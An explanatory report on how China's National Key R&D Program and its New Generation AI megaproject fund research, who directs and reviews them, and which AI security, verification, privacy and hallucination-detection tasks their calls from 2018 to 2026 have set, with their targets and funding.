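# China's National Key Research and Development Program, the New Generation AI Project and Their AI Security Research

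## What are these programmes, and how does a project get funded?

The National Key Research and Development Program (国家重点研发计划, the Key Program for short) is a Chinese central government plan that pays universities, research institutes and companies to work on problems the state has picked in advance. A separate national project, "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" (the AI megaproject), does the same for AI alone. Both developed under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST, in Chinese 科技部). For each, officials and experts draw up a list of research tasks with targets and funding terms, publish it as a call guideline (申报指南), and invite teams to bid. A scientist whose idea fits no task on the list has to seek funding elsewhere, for instance from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, which supports research that scientists propose themselves.

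### Two channels

The Key Program came out of a reform of research funding that the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered in 2014. Ministries had been running dozens of plans that overlapped considerably. The new programme began in 2016 and absorbed the best known of these: the 973 Program for basic research, the 863 Program for high technology, and the National Key Technology R&D Program, which served industry and public services. It also absorbed several smaller funds.

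The Key Program consists of special programmes (重点专项), each with its own theme, budget and calls, so there is no single annual call. One special programme may cover its field from basic research to demonstration. In December 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, 工业和信息化部 (2025), opened calls for seven of them in one notice, including industrial software, intelligent robots and new-energy vehicles. In the 2023 guideline for advanced computing and emerging software, 科技部's *“先进计算与新兴软件”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南*, MOST offered 597 million yuan for 18 tasks, more than it offered for the whole AI megaproject in 2020, 2021 or 2022.

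The AI megaproject is newer and narrower than the National Key Research and Development Program. In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of China leading the world in AI by 2030, and MOST set up the megaproject to carry out the plan. The megaproject was originally one of several large state projects under the title Science and Technology Innovation 2030. Its first call was MOST's guideline for 2018, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*. It is now titled a National Science and Technology Major Project, and since a reform that began in 2023, a project office has issued its guidelines instead of MOST.

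The two channels are officially separate, but readers of Chinese AI papers can easily confuse them. The Key Program's rules of March 2024, reprinted in 北京林业大学's *国家重点研发计划上位管理制度汇编* (2026), a compendium by Beijing Forestry University, require teams to mark their results with the project number and the English words "National Key R&D Program of China". Megaproject teams often use the same English phrase. In a joint notice of July 2022 on how many projects one scientist may hold, MOST, the finance ministry and the natural science foundation listed Key Program projects and Science and Technology Innovation 2030 projects as different categories. MOST had made the same distinction a year earlier in 科技部 (2021), the notice that opened the megaproject's 2021 call. The project number is therefore a safer guide to the funding source than the English phrase.

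In the calls, the word *anquan* (安全) can mean safety (no accidental harm) or security (protection from attack). In 科技部's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, the 2020 guideline, it appears in the title of a task on cars that a human and a computer drive together, where it plainly means not crashing. In 科技部's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*, the 2021 guideline, a task on machine learning with "data *anquan*" is about leaks and hostile tampering. A task on "AI *anquan*" can be about either or both, and only the text under the title shows which. An English headline about Chinese money for "AI safety" may therefore refer to a task about hacking.

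### What the megaproject has offered

MOST (科技部) set out the megaproject's goal in its 2022 guideline, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2022年度项目申报指南*, as steady technical innovation in AI and its deep integration with the economy and society. It named five lines of work, from big-data intelligence to autonomous systems, and promised to deal properly with any new problems AI might bring. The project office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) set a wider goal in its guideline for the first batch of 2026 projects, *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. It wants Chinese AI to reach a world-leading level overall and to be used much more widely in the economy, society and national defence, and it wants the country to have a fairly complete system of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms.

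The 2022 goal mentioned neither defence nor law. The 2017 plan already listed both among its aims for 2030, so their later addition to the goal is not a shift in policy. The project office seems to have gone back to the 2017 plan. The tasks don't match the goal very closely. All six in the 2026 batch serve AI for scientific research, and none deals with defence or legislation. In 2022, when the goal didn't mention law, MOST offered funding for a study of how to legislate for trustworthy AI.

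Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025) lists application dates but no tasks or funding amounts.

| Call | Issuer or announcer | Tasks | State funds (million yuan) | Matching funds (applicants : state) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 科技部 | 16 | 870 | At least 1:1 for common technologies, 2:1 for sensors and chips |
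| 2020 | 科技部 | 22 | 560 | At least 2:1 for common technologies and applications, 1:1 for sensors and chips |
| 2021 | 科技部 | 21 | 534 | At least 2:1 for most tasks outside theory, 4:1 for two farming tasks |
| 2022 | 科技部 | 16 | 472 | At least 2:1 for most tasks outside theory and science |
| 2025, first batch | Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
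| 2026, first batch | 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室 | 6 | None stated | At least 4:1 for every task |

The four MOST calls total 2,436 million yuan for 75 tasks. The annual total fell by 46 per cent between 2018 and 2022. Funding per task fell faster at first, from about 54 million yuan in 2018 to about 25 million in 2020 and 2021, then rose slightly to about 30 million. The 2026 guideline has no budget, so it doesn't show whether the total kept falling. The number of tasks is a poor measure of size, because the project office allowed for up to 43 projects under just six tasks.

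It is also unclear whether there were calls in 2019, 2023 and 2024. No public guideline for those years has been found, but this is weak evidence that there were no calls, because MOST marked the 2022 guideline as visible only to registered users of the state's research management website. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026), a notice for the university's own staff, also directs applicants to a login page for the list of tasks. The 2026 batch is labelled "public projects", which suggests that there are other projects that are not public.

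### Following a bid from start to finish

The procedure is clearest for the Key Program, because the 2024 rules and several ministries' detailed versions of them are public. The megaproject has followed much the same procedure.

The ministry or other institution responsible for a special programme (the responsible body) starts the funding process by writing a guideline for each year, based on an implementation plan that MOST has approved. Its staff check the draft against a national database for overlap with other projects. Under the natural resources ministry's version of the rules, staff may not dictate a technical method, openly or in disguise, and experts who helped to write the guideline may not apply under it that year.

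A draft may then go out for comment. In September 2024, MOST circulated a draft call for a special programme on cooperation between governments (科技部, *国家重点研发计划“政府间国际科技创新合作”重点专项2025年度第一批项目申报指南*, 2024). It published the final call on 5 November (科技部, 2024). After publication, bidders in the Key Program usually have at least 50 days to apply. The megaproject now seems to allow less time. NYU Shanghai posted its notice of the 2026 batch on 17 June, and the deadline was 16 July.

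Teams bid in one round or two. The megaproject's 2021 call had two. Teams first sent an outline of about 3,000 characters, which a ministry, a provincial science department or an approved industry body had to recommend. Reviewers judged the outlines without meeting the teams and kept three to four times as many as MOST meant to fund. The selected teams had 30 days to write a full bid, which they then defended by video. If a task attracted no more teams than there were projects to award, the review of that task stopped and MOST reworked it for a later call. In the one-round form, which the industry ministry used for all seven of its calls in December 2025, teams write the full bid at once. This saves months, but the losing teams waste a lot of work on full bids.

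A managing agency (专业机构), a professional body working for the ministry, receives bids and organises reviews. The responsible body approves the winners, and the two sides sign a task contract (任务书) that sets out the targets and how they will be tested. The first payment should follow within 30 days. Teams report every year, and under the natural resources ministry's rules the agency also holds a mid-term check on projects of three years or more. The final assessment takes place within six months of the project's end. Experts compare the results with the contract and grade the project pass or fail. A team may keep unspent money for further research if it passes, but must return it if it fails.

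Because so much depends on the contract, the targets in the guideline matter more than the text around them. In 2018 MOST generally left bidders to propose their own targets, but from 2020 on it attached numbers to most tasks. Some are easy to check, such as a 2021 task on livestock disease that required a diagnostic service covering at least 400 million chickens and 20 million pigs. Others are harder to take seriously. In 2026 the project office asked for "scientific agents", AI systems that form hypotheses and plan experiments, with a task success rate of at least 95 per cent, at least 30,000 users and at least five scientific breakthroughs, but it did not define a breakthrough. An inspector can count users but will have to take somebody's word for the rest, and a team that knows this will probably concentrate on the targets that can be counted.

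The number of projects per person is also limited. According to NYU Shanghai, a project leader in the 2026 batch may submit only one bid, must spend at least six months a year on the project, and must have been born in 1966 or later. Anyone who already leads a project or sub-project in either channel may not lead a new bid. Leaders and core members may take part in at most two projects, counting running projects and new bids across the two channels. Since 2023, officials have also checked leaders against the natural science foundation's largest grants. Although the channels are separate, these limits mean that even a well-known professor has to choose which tasks to take on.

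### The horse race

Usually one team, or one team per field, wins a task. In a "horse race" (赛马制), however, the state pays several teams to work on the same task at once. The national forestry administration's rules, also reprinted in the 北京林业大学 compendium, define this most fully. Under these rules, horse races are for urgent and risky tasks, in the hope that at least one team will succeed. Teams start in parallel along different technical routes, inspectors test them at set points, and the results determine how many teams continue to receive money.

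The megaproject had a mild form of this from 2020. If the two best bids for a task scored about the same and took clearly different routes, MOST could fund both for a first stage, then compare them and decide how to continue. The 2022 task on foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) went further, though not under that name. Up to eight teams would get one year each, take the same tests on a common platform, and compete for further money. In 2026 the project office used the term itself for one task, with three teams competing to build tools that find and repair false statements by AI in scientific work. The 18 projects it allowed for scientific agents are not an example of this, since they are spread over nine fields such as chemistry and drug discovery.

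A race costs more per result, and the losers' work may go to waste. It makes sense when nobody knows which method will work, and that fairly describes the problem of AI models making false statements.

### Who pays: matching funds

For most projects, the grant covers only part of the cost, and applicants must add matching funds. The guidelines express these as a minimum ratio of applicants' money to the state's. At a ratio of *r*:1, the state pays 1/(1 + *r*) of the total.

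For a state grant of 10 million yuan, applicants must raise 20 million at a ratio of 2:1, which applied to many tasks in 2022, and the state pays a third of the 30 million total. At 4:1, which applies to every task in the 2026 batch, they must raise 40 million, and the state pays a fifth of the 50 million total. MOST had already applied the 4:1 ratio to the two farming tasks in 2021, but it is also high by the standards of the Key Program. In its 2023 transport call, *“交通载运装备与智能交通技术”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南*, MOST asked for 2:1 on common technologies and 3:1 on demonstration projects, which are closest to the market.

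The matching requirement can decide whether a university bids at all. Under the Key Program's funding rules, in a text dated September 2021, matching money must be cash, cannot come from other central government funds, and needs a written commitment from whoever provides it. A laboratory therefore cannot count its existing equipment or a grant from the natural science foundation. It seems likely that the megaproject applies the same rules, in which case a university needs a company or a local government to provide the money. In 2022 MOST spared academic teams most of this by requiring no matching money for work on theory, the legislation study, or the use of AI for major scientific problems. The 2026 tasks are also about AI for science, but a university would have to add 40 million yuan to a grant of 10 million.

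A company is better placed because it can put in money it would perhaps have spent on the problem anyway and treat the grant as a discount. In 2022 MOST reserved some industrial tasks, such as steelmaking, for bids led by companies. But at 4:1 matching, the grant covers only a fifth of the cost, and it comes with conditions. The project office wants the results of the 2026 batch to lean towards open source and Chinese hardware and software, and teams must fit them into shared national platforms as the responsible body directs. A firm that pays four fifths of the cost may not want its competitors to use what it has built.

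## Who directs the programmes, and which experts advise and review?

Until 2023, nearly every decision about the two channels went through MOST. The ministry made research policy, wrote the calls, and owned the agency that handled bids for AI projects. A reform that year put a new Communist Party commission above the ministry and transferred most special programmes to other ministries and agencies. Information on who does what in the Key Program is now public. Much less is public about the AI megaproject, and its public guideline for 2026 doesn't name the responsible body.

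### Before 2023

MOST (科技部) itself drafted the megaproject's 2020 guideline, and the High Technology Research and Development Center, which was part of MOST, acted as managing agency for AI projects. The Key Program's 2021 funding rules, reprinted in the 北京林业大学 compendium, required government departments to leave individual projects to managing agencies, but an agency could release money only after MOST had reviewed its list of proposed projects.

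MOST was under the State Council. According to *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System* (Naughton, Cheung and colleagues, 2023), the Council's main body for science policy from 2018 was a "leading small group", a committee of senior officials that coordinates ministries. Premier Li Keqiang chaired the group, Vice Premier Liu He was his deputy, and its office was in MOST. Other groups dealt with reforming the research system, the long-term science plan and building national laboratories.

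### A Party commission above the ministry

In March 2023 the leadership announced a Central Science and Technology Commission, which belongs to the Party, not the government. It absorbed all four groups. A leading small group mostly coordinates, whereas the Commission can make policy and issue rules in its own name. Naughton and colleagues conclude that the State Council is no longer the main designer of Chinese science policy.

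According to the research firm China Policy's summary of the published reform plan, the Commission decides on major national research tasks and projects, coordinates national laboratories, and oversees technology with both military and civilian uses. Two existing expert bodies, the National Science and Technology Advisory Committee and a national committee on research ethics, now report to it.

Naughton and colleagues see the Commission as the fourth top-level technology body that China has set up in response to a foreign threat. The first, founded in 1962 after the split with the Soviet Union, oversaw the development of nuclear weapons. The next two followed the sanctions of 1989 and the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The researchers expect the Commission to push research towards practical results, although the leadership has also taken steps to protect basic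 research.

MOST lost projects in the reform but gained rank. *The Technocracy* (2024), an analysis by the American think tank MacroPolo, describes the whole ministry as the Commission's executive office. According to the analysis, other agencies will treat anything MOST issues as the will of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest leadership group.

### Who runs the Key Program now

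The rules of March 2024 leave MOST in control of the beginning and end of a special programme. Ministries, local governments and companies can propose one. MOST assesses the proposals and recommends which to adopt, with a responsible body for each. That body then writes an implementation plan, which includes a budget and a managing agency. MOST and the finance ministry assess the plan, and the National Science and Technology Advisory Committee comments on it before it is submitted for approval. When the programme ends, MOST and the finance ministry evaluate the results, and they take that evaluation into account when they next look for a responsible body.

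The responsible body is now in charge of everything in between. It issues the calls for proposals, approves the winners and is accountable for the programme's performance. The managing agency reports directly to it.

In a notice of December 2025, the industry ministry (工业和信息化部) issued calls for seven special programmes and described itself as the responsible body for all of them. One was "Advanced Computing and Emerging Software", for which MOST had written the call in 2023.

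The high technology department does most of the work inside the industry ministry. Under the ministry's July 2024 rules, it leads the drafting of plans and calls, selects the managing agency, and checks the agency's list of winners. The Party group, the committee of Party members that leads the ministry, must approve both the calls and the winners.

MOST still issues some calls itself. Its international cooperation department (科技部国际合作司) issued the first batch for 2026 under "Intergovernmental International Science and Technology Innovation Cooperation" and related special programmes.

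| Function | Before the reform | Key Program now | AI megaproject now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall direction of science policy | State Council and its leading groups | Central Science and Technology Commission | Central Science and Technology Commission |
| Writing the calls | MOST | Responsible body | Project office |
| Handling bids and reviews | Managing agency, for AI one owned by MOST | Managing agency that answers to the responsible body | Not public |
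| Approving the winners | Managing agency, after MOST's review | Responsible body | Not public |

### Who is responsible for the AI megaproject?

The project office (新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室) refers several times to a responsible body in its 2026 guideline but names no institution or person. NYU Shanghai lists only the project office as sponsor of the call. No reliable public source seems to identify the responsible body, where the project office is based, or who heads the office.

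The AI guideline does not name the responsible body, but this omission is not the rule for national projects. In March 2026 the National Natural Science Foundation of China (国家自然科学基金委员会) named itself as the responsible body in the opening paragraph of a call for "Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Research", another of the large projects that began under Science and Technology Innovation 2030. However, that paragraph was in a covering notice, and the AI guideline is only an attachment to such a notice, so the name may not have been withheld deliberately.

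The 2023 reform moved the managing agency, the High Technology Center, from MOST to the natural science foundation. But nothing in the 2026 guideline connects the foundation with the AI megaproject, so the move doesn't settle who directs the megaproject.

The guideline's task on scientific agents gives one clue about what kind of organisation the responsible body is. Winning teams must install their agents on that body's own "interdisciplinary scientific discovery system" and offer them to users there. A ministry would not normally have such a system, but a large laboratory might. The Key Program's rules allow an organisation other than a ministry, such as a local government or a general contractor, to lead a special programme. If the megaproject allows the same, the responsible body may be a research organisation. This is a guess, but if it is right, the institution that directs the megaproject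 also has a stake in the platform to which the winners are paid to add agents.

### The officials

Ding Xuexiang is the Commission's director. The latest official report to call him director seems to be Xinhua's *Senior Chinese official urges steady, sustained sci-tech progress* (2026), from late January. He was still speaking on science policy in July, as vice premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026). Naughton and colleagues predicted in 2023 that Xi Jinping would chair the Commission, with Ding as his deputy. Ding started out as a researcher at a materials institute in Shanghai. He later spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff, so Xi probably has strong influence even without chairing the Commission. MacroPolo tracked Ding's visits to companies, universities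 and laboratories over six months of 2024 and inferred that he wants research to reach the market faster.

Yin Hejun was minister of science and technology in January 2026, when he gave the work report at the national science conference (Li and Liu, 2026, *Key Sci-tech Tasks Set for 2026*). His title and Ding's have not been confirmed for late 2026, so either may have changed since. Which vice minister is in charge of AI is also unconfirmed.

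### Experts who advise

Officials consult experts in four different roles, and only two of these give an expert any direct influence over who receives money.

The State Council's 2017 AI plan provided for a strategic advisory committee, which studies long-term questions and comments on major decisions. Its first head was Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and former president of Zhejiang University. A committee like this can influence the state's priorities, but it does not choose between bids.

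A separate governance committee deals with principles for AI. In June 2019 it published eight principles for "responsible AI", including that AI should be *anquan* and controllable. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee. He also works on AI safety in the sense of frontier risk (severe harm from the most capable systems), and in 2024 he co-authored an article in *Science* on extreme risks from AI. His post does not show that people with his concerns write the calls. The committee's principles are general, and somebody has to turn a concern into a target that an inspector can test before it can become a research task.

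### Experts who write the calls

The industry ministry's rules are the clearest guide to how the expert groups fit together. One group writes the implementation plan for a special programme, which sets its tasks and goals for several years. Another writes each year's guideline based on that plan, and must include some of the experts who wrote the plan. A standing advisory committee comments on both the plan and the guideline. Once projects are running, the managing agency has its own group of "responsible experts", who help check contracts, progress and results. The agency may recruit them from either drafting group.

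This overlap is useful because the people who set a target know what they meant by it, but it also lets a small number of experts influence a programme for years. The ministry tries to limit this influence by rotating experts and considering their age, employer, speciality and experience abroad when it forms a group.

Officials have sometimes published the names of the experts who drafted a programme's application guidelines. One example is the 2019 list for a special programme on the basic science behind "transformative technologies", *“变革性技术关键科学问题”重点专项2019年度项目申报指南编制专家组*. It gives the names, employers and titles of 17 people. Nine worked at universities, six at institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one at an oil company's research institute and one at an institute for intelligent manufacturing. The list doesn't identify a chair or show who wrote which task. Even a list this limited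 would show whether anyone who works on AI security took part in drafting the AI megaproject's guidelines.

### May the authors bid?

In its December 2025 notice, the industry ministry stated that experts who helped write a special programme's implementation plan, or that year's guideline, may not in principle apply for its projects or lead any of the sub-projects into which a project may be divided. This rule is meant to prevent experts from writing a call for a task that only their own laboratory can do.

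Someone who helps write a single guideline cannot apply to that year's call. Someone who helps write an implementation plan seems to be barred for as long as the plan is in force, which may be five years. This is a real drawback for an active scientist, and it could make it harder to recruit the best people as authors.

The words "in principle" (原则上) allow exceptions, but the notice has no criteria for them. The 2021 eligibility conditions for one of the Science and Technology Innovation 2030 projects contained the same ban without these words. As worded, the ban applies to the author personally and not to the author's university, colleagues or former students, so a laboratory could still benefit from a task that its director helped to write. Chinese AI research is concentrated in a limited number of strong institutions, so a ban on whole institutions would probably exclude many of the best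 teams.

Other rules cover part of this gap. Government officials, including those who manage research programmes, may not bid at all. The industry ministry must put a draft guideline out for public comment, which gives rival teams a chance to object if a task looks tailored to one team, and it may not prescribe a technical route. After the review, however, the high technology department asks the guideline's authors to check that the proposed winners match the guideline and that the agency followed the procedure. An author who may not bid can therefore still have a say in whether a colleague's bid succeeds.

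### Experts who judge the bids

The managing agency normally picks reviewers from a national database of experts. It checks their research integrity records beforehand, and reviewers must withdraw if they have a conflict of interest. Under the health commission's version of the rules, which covers selection in more detail, its agency draws some reviewers at random from the broad field and picks others for their knowledge of the narrow topic. Random selection makes lobbying harder, but it produces panels with many non-specialists.

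MOST (科技部) published a list of the reviewers for the first batch of video interviews in the brain science project's 2021 call. The list has 168 people, with their names, titles and employers, sorted into ten groups with the tasks each group judged. Every group has at least one senior accountant, 24 in total, because reviewers judge the budget together with the science.

The group for "bionic intelligent unmanned systems", one of the tasks closest to AI, had 17 members. Three were accountants, and the rest included computer scientists, engineers, two hospital physicians and a specialist in laboratory animals. Such a panel can probably tell a serious team from a weak one, but it may find it harder to choose between two good technical approaches.

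At least one reviewer on the list, Cao Xiaochun, also works on AI security. Cao, then at the Institute of Information Engineering of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has published on attacks that fool image-recognition systems. He sat in the group for new methods of recording and controlling nerve activity, so his place on the panel is weak evidence of how the state judges security research.

A losing team can use a list like this to check whether a competitor's close colleague sat on the panel, but not to see how anyone voted, because the list has no scores. It is unclear whether MOST ever published a comparable list for the AI megaproject.

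### Closer control or a cleaner division of labour?

Some analysts think the Party wanted more control over research when it made the reform. Naughton and colleagues argue that the Commission makes science policy more centralised and more driven by security, and they expect this to harm Chinese science. MacroPolo takes a similar view of the Party's aims and argues that public research money will now go to projects that match the Commission's priorities. It cites new rules that MOST pressed the industry ministry, the environment ministry and the Chinese Academy of Engineering to adopt.

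The evidence for this is strong at the top and weaker at lower levels. MacroPolo says the new ministry rules emphasise the Commission's oversight, but the Commission is not named in the industry ministry's published rules or in the general rules of March 2024. Under these rules, control runs through MOST and the ministry's own Party group. Party groups led Chinese ministries long before 2023, so their role is not in itself a sign of tighter control. The Commission could still exert a lot of influence through the approval of implementation plans, since the general rules specify only that plans are submitted upward "according to procedure".

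The other reading of the reform is more favourable. A ministry that makes research policy, writes the calls and owns the agency that handles the bids has little reason to admit that a programme has failed. Since the reform, MOST can inspect other ministries' work without having to defend its own choice of winning bids. Ministries that know an industry should also be better at judging what it needs. These are sensible reasons for the change, and they are compatible with the first reading, because the leadership may want both more control and less waste.

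But the reform only moved much of the conflict of interest. The industry ministry, which is supposed to promote software and robotics, now also writes the calls in these fields, approves the winners, and tells them whether they have passed their final assessment. MOST's inspections are the main outside check, and their value depends on whether MOST is willing to embarrass a ministry of equal rank. Its new position as the Commission's office should help. Outsiders can't judge how well the separation works for the AI megaproject until they know which institution is responsible for it.

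## What AI security research have the calls asked for?

Seven guidelines from the two channels, for calls between 2018 and 2026, contain 132 tasks. Ten of these are mainly about the safety, security or governance of AI itself. Many others use AI to protect public order, which Chinese officials also call *anquan*. In 2020, for example, MOST asked for software to gather information from 100,000 public sources in at least 20 languages and pick out "social risks".

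### The first tasks, 2018 to 2021

No task in the 2018 guideline from the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) is mainly about AI security. Task 1.1, on new kinds of neural network, includes adversarial attacks and security in a long list of topics, but its stated goal is to make neural networks useful for more practical problems. Task 1.6, on keeping a human in the loop, comes closer to a safety concern because it aims partly to avoid bad decisions and "system loss of control" (系统失控) arising from the limits of AI. Loss of control here seems to mean a machine failing in conditions it can't handle, not a capable system acting against its operators. Bidders set their own targets that year, so the guideline has no measure of success for either task.

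The 2020 guideline from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) made AI security a task of its own. Task 2.1, "AI security theory and verification platform", covers checking that a neural network behaves as it should and defending it against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to make it give a wrong output. For testing, which means trying many inputs and looking for errors, MOST listed several methods from ordinary software engineering. One is differential testing, where several programs get the same input and any difference in their outputs points to a possible fault. The task also includes formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. For a neural network, this can mean proving that the output stays within set limits for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried.

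Proving that a large network is safe is much harder than testing it, so the 2020 call set a lower minimum size for verification. Teams had to verify at least three common types of deep learning model with at least a million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while their defences and tests had to work on networks with around a hundred million. In 2022, MOST wanted teams to train models with at least 100 billion parameters, 100,000 times the minimum for formal verification. A team could therefore meet the 2020 verification target with methods that didn't work on the models MOST was funding two years later. The 2020 call also required at least three automated techniques for attack and defence, and a platform for simulated attacks on AI systems.

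The other safety task that year, 2.3, covered cars that a human and a computer drive together. MOST named several things to measure, such as how accurately the system predicts the driver's intentions and how quickly it reassigns control in an emergency, but left their thresholds to the teams. The only fixed minimum was for drivers' subjective ratings, which had to be at least 8 out of 10 for predictability and satisfaction. MOST set no target for crashes or near misses.

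The security task in the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2021 guideline, 2.6, is mostly about privacy. It covers ways for many devices to train a shared model while protecting private data, such as by computing on encrypted data or adding noise so that the results reveal little about any one person. It also covers defences against adversarial examples and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. The methods had to work in at least four common software frameworks, including the Chinese PaddlePaddle and MindSpore, and on a million devices. An inspector can check those numbers, but the security target is only "good" resistance to attack, with no figure or list of attacks.

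Task 1.1 in the same call, on causal reasoning, is less closely related to safety. MOST hoped that models that learn causes instead of coincidences would be safer, more robust and easier to explain. This is plausible, since a model that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. But none of the task's targets measures safety.

### Testing and legislation in 2022

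The Key Program has the firmest security targets. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南* (2022) is the guideline for a special programme called "Cyberspace Security Governance". Most of its 26 tasks are about networks and data, but three are about AI.

Task 1.1 overlaps with the megaproject's privacy task from the previous year. Teams had to train models in a way that resists tampering and theft, detect more than 98 per cent of attacks, and lose no more than 5 per cent of the model's accuracy. On encrypted data, they had to train a model of at least a million parameters in hours and make predictions in seconds, with an accuracy loss of no more than 3 per cent. MOST also required them to state their security assumptions, meaning what an attacker can see and do. This matters because a high detection rate against unskilled attackers may be less useful than a lower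 rate against skilled ones.

Task 2.8, on assessing the security of algorithms and monitoring their risks, is the most ambitious security task in any of the seven calls. MOST wanted:

- a map of threats to at least 100 types of AI algorithm and model
- tools that detect at least 100 methods of attack with at least 90 per cent accuracy
- a "sandbox", or isolated test environment, for monitoring an algorithm from data collection to final decisions
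- a demonstration platform that monitors at least 80 per cent of algorithms in "key fields", with nodes in at least three provinces.

The platform was to become part of a national defence system for AI. A single project seems unlikely to achieve this. Apart from five small grants for young scientists, the state money in the call averaged about 17 million yuan per task, and a research team cannot make companies hand over their algorithms. MOST didn't define the key fields, so a team could reach 80 per cent by choosing them narrowly. The testing tools are a more realistic goal. They include methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants through the training data. Still, 90 per cent accuracy on known attacks is weak evidence of how well the tools would work against new ones.

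In its 2022 guideline for the megaproject, MOST asked for research on how to legislate for trustworthy AI (Task 5.6). The researchers had to examine the transparency, fairness, controllability and accountability of algorithms, propose a system of algorithm audits, and design a scheme for identifying and grading the risks of AI products. They also had to produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards and reports, run at least five social experiments, and review how well at least ten existing legal regimes fit AI.

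The risk scheme had to cover only three types of risk, and MOST didn't specify them. A team could have included severe harm from advanced AI, but could equally have chosen privacy, discrimination and traffic accidents. The targets also measure only output, so 20 weak proposals would count as much as 20 good ones unless the experts at the final assessment were stricter.

Elsewhere in the 2022 guideline, trust is one aim among several. Task 3.3, on foundation models, required teams to raise a model's "trustworthiness" by 20 per cent by adding knowledge to it, and to show that the gain was statistically significant. MOST didn't define trustworthiness, so a significance test can show that a gain is unlikely to be luck, but not that the team measured the right thing. Task 3.1, on cooperation between people and machines, set a target of raising users' trust by 20 per cent. Meeting it could make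 a system more dangerous if people come to trust it more than they should.

Task 1.1 was for young scientists, with up to eight projects of at most 5 million yuan each. MOST wanted them to work on obstacles to AI that is "safe and trustworthy" (安全可信) and can generalise, cooperate and evolve. Applicants could choose part of this list, so every project could have left safety out.

### Recommender systems, banks and the police

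Much of the governance work in the Key Program is about what people see online. Task 2.19 of "Cyberspace Security Governance" covers the security assessment of recommender algorithms, which pick the next video or article for a user. China's Ministry of Science and Technology wanted teams to develop at least 40 indicators for monitoring these algorithms and to assess at least ten platforms. Teams also had to sort at least 3 million users into detailed groups, including minors and people in "special occupations", and monitor how harmful material and "positive energy" (正能量, uplifting content that officials approve of) spread in each group.

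One unusual target in this task required teams to make a recommender show users information outside their preferences, with an exposure rate of at least 30 per cent, and then recognise the planted information with at least 80 per cent accuracy. This makes sense as a security test, because an outsider who can manipulate a recommender has found a weakness in it. But MOST wanted teams to work on the "use" (利用) of such interference as well as its detection, and the same tools can also be used to plant propaganda.

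MOST returned to the subject in 2023, in its guideline for the special programme "Social Governance and Smart Society". Task 3.1 concerns video and audio platforms, whose profit-driven recommendation algorithms MOST blamed for drawing audiences away from "mainstream values". Teams had to simulate a platform's recommendations with at least 85 per cent accuracy, then find at least 70 per cent of the flaws that lead to content whose "orientation" (导向) officials consider wrong. This method lets a regulator inspect an algorithm without seeing its code, so it could also help find discrimination or fraud.

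Task 4.1 in the same guideline is closer to what Western researchers usually mean by trustworthy AI. It covers making synthetic financial data and building tools to find risks, such as discrimination and privacy breaches, in banks' models. The tools had to cover at least five kinds of model, including credit rating and fraud detection, and identify at least 90 per cent of risks in actual use. At least six financial institutions, including a regulator, had to try them. The 90 per cent target is difficult to verify because nobody has a complete list of the risks in a working bank model. Task 4.2 includes tools for explaining models and checking their robustness, but its main purpose is to catch money laundering in cross-border trade.

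Many of the programme's other tasks serve the police, the courts and market regulators. One covers tools for kidnapping cases, including a system that matches photographs of the same face taken 20 years apart. Another uses satellite images to detect illegal border crossings. "Cyberspace Security Governance" also has tasks on linking online accounts to real people, tracing false information on social networks, defending networks with methods from game theory, and collecting scientific intelligence from open sources. These tasks all use AI as a tool, and failures of the AI itself are at most a side issue.

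MOST required AI projects in the 2023 programme to follow the ethics norms of the national AI governance committee, which published the eight principles in 2019. This grant condition gives the committee some influence on funded research, but the guideline has no target for how well a team follows the norms.

### The 2026 task on false statements

The megaproject's first 2026 batch has six tasks, one of which is about the reliability of AI. The tasks in its first 2025 batch do not seem to be public.

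Task 4.1 is for tools that find and repair "hallucinations", the false statements that AI models produce, in scientific work. The project office, 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室, lists four problems: distorted facts, citations that nobody can verify, reasoning that looks coherent but contradicts known mechanisms, and experiments that are impossible to carry out. It adds two problems specific to AI agents. Attackers may "poison" an outside tool that an agent relies on, and agents working together may amplify each other's errors. The word "alignment" (对齐) in the task's title means agreement with scientific mechanisms, not with human values or intentions.

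Three teams will compete for two years. Their main targets are:

| What the tools must do | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Trace where data came from | 85% accuracy |
| Detect out-of-date knowledge | 80% accuracy |
| Detect false citations | 90% detection rate and 90% accuracy |
| Detect and repair known hallucinations, other listed errors and at least ten new types of security risk | 90% accuracy |
| Reduce the average hallucination rate in core uses | 15% |
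| Increase the share of proposals that are feasible | 15% |

The meaning of these numbers depends on the test, and each team has to build its own benchmark, covering at least ten research fields. Even an honest team can end up writing questions that suit its tool. Three teams may also produce three different benchmarks, which would make their scores incomparable. MOST avoided this problem in the 2022 foundation model task by making all teams take the same tests on a common platform. The project office may do the same through the task contracts, but the guideline doesn't require it.

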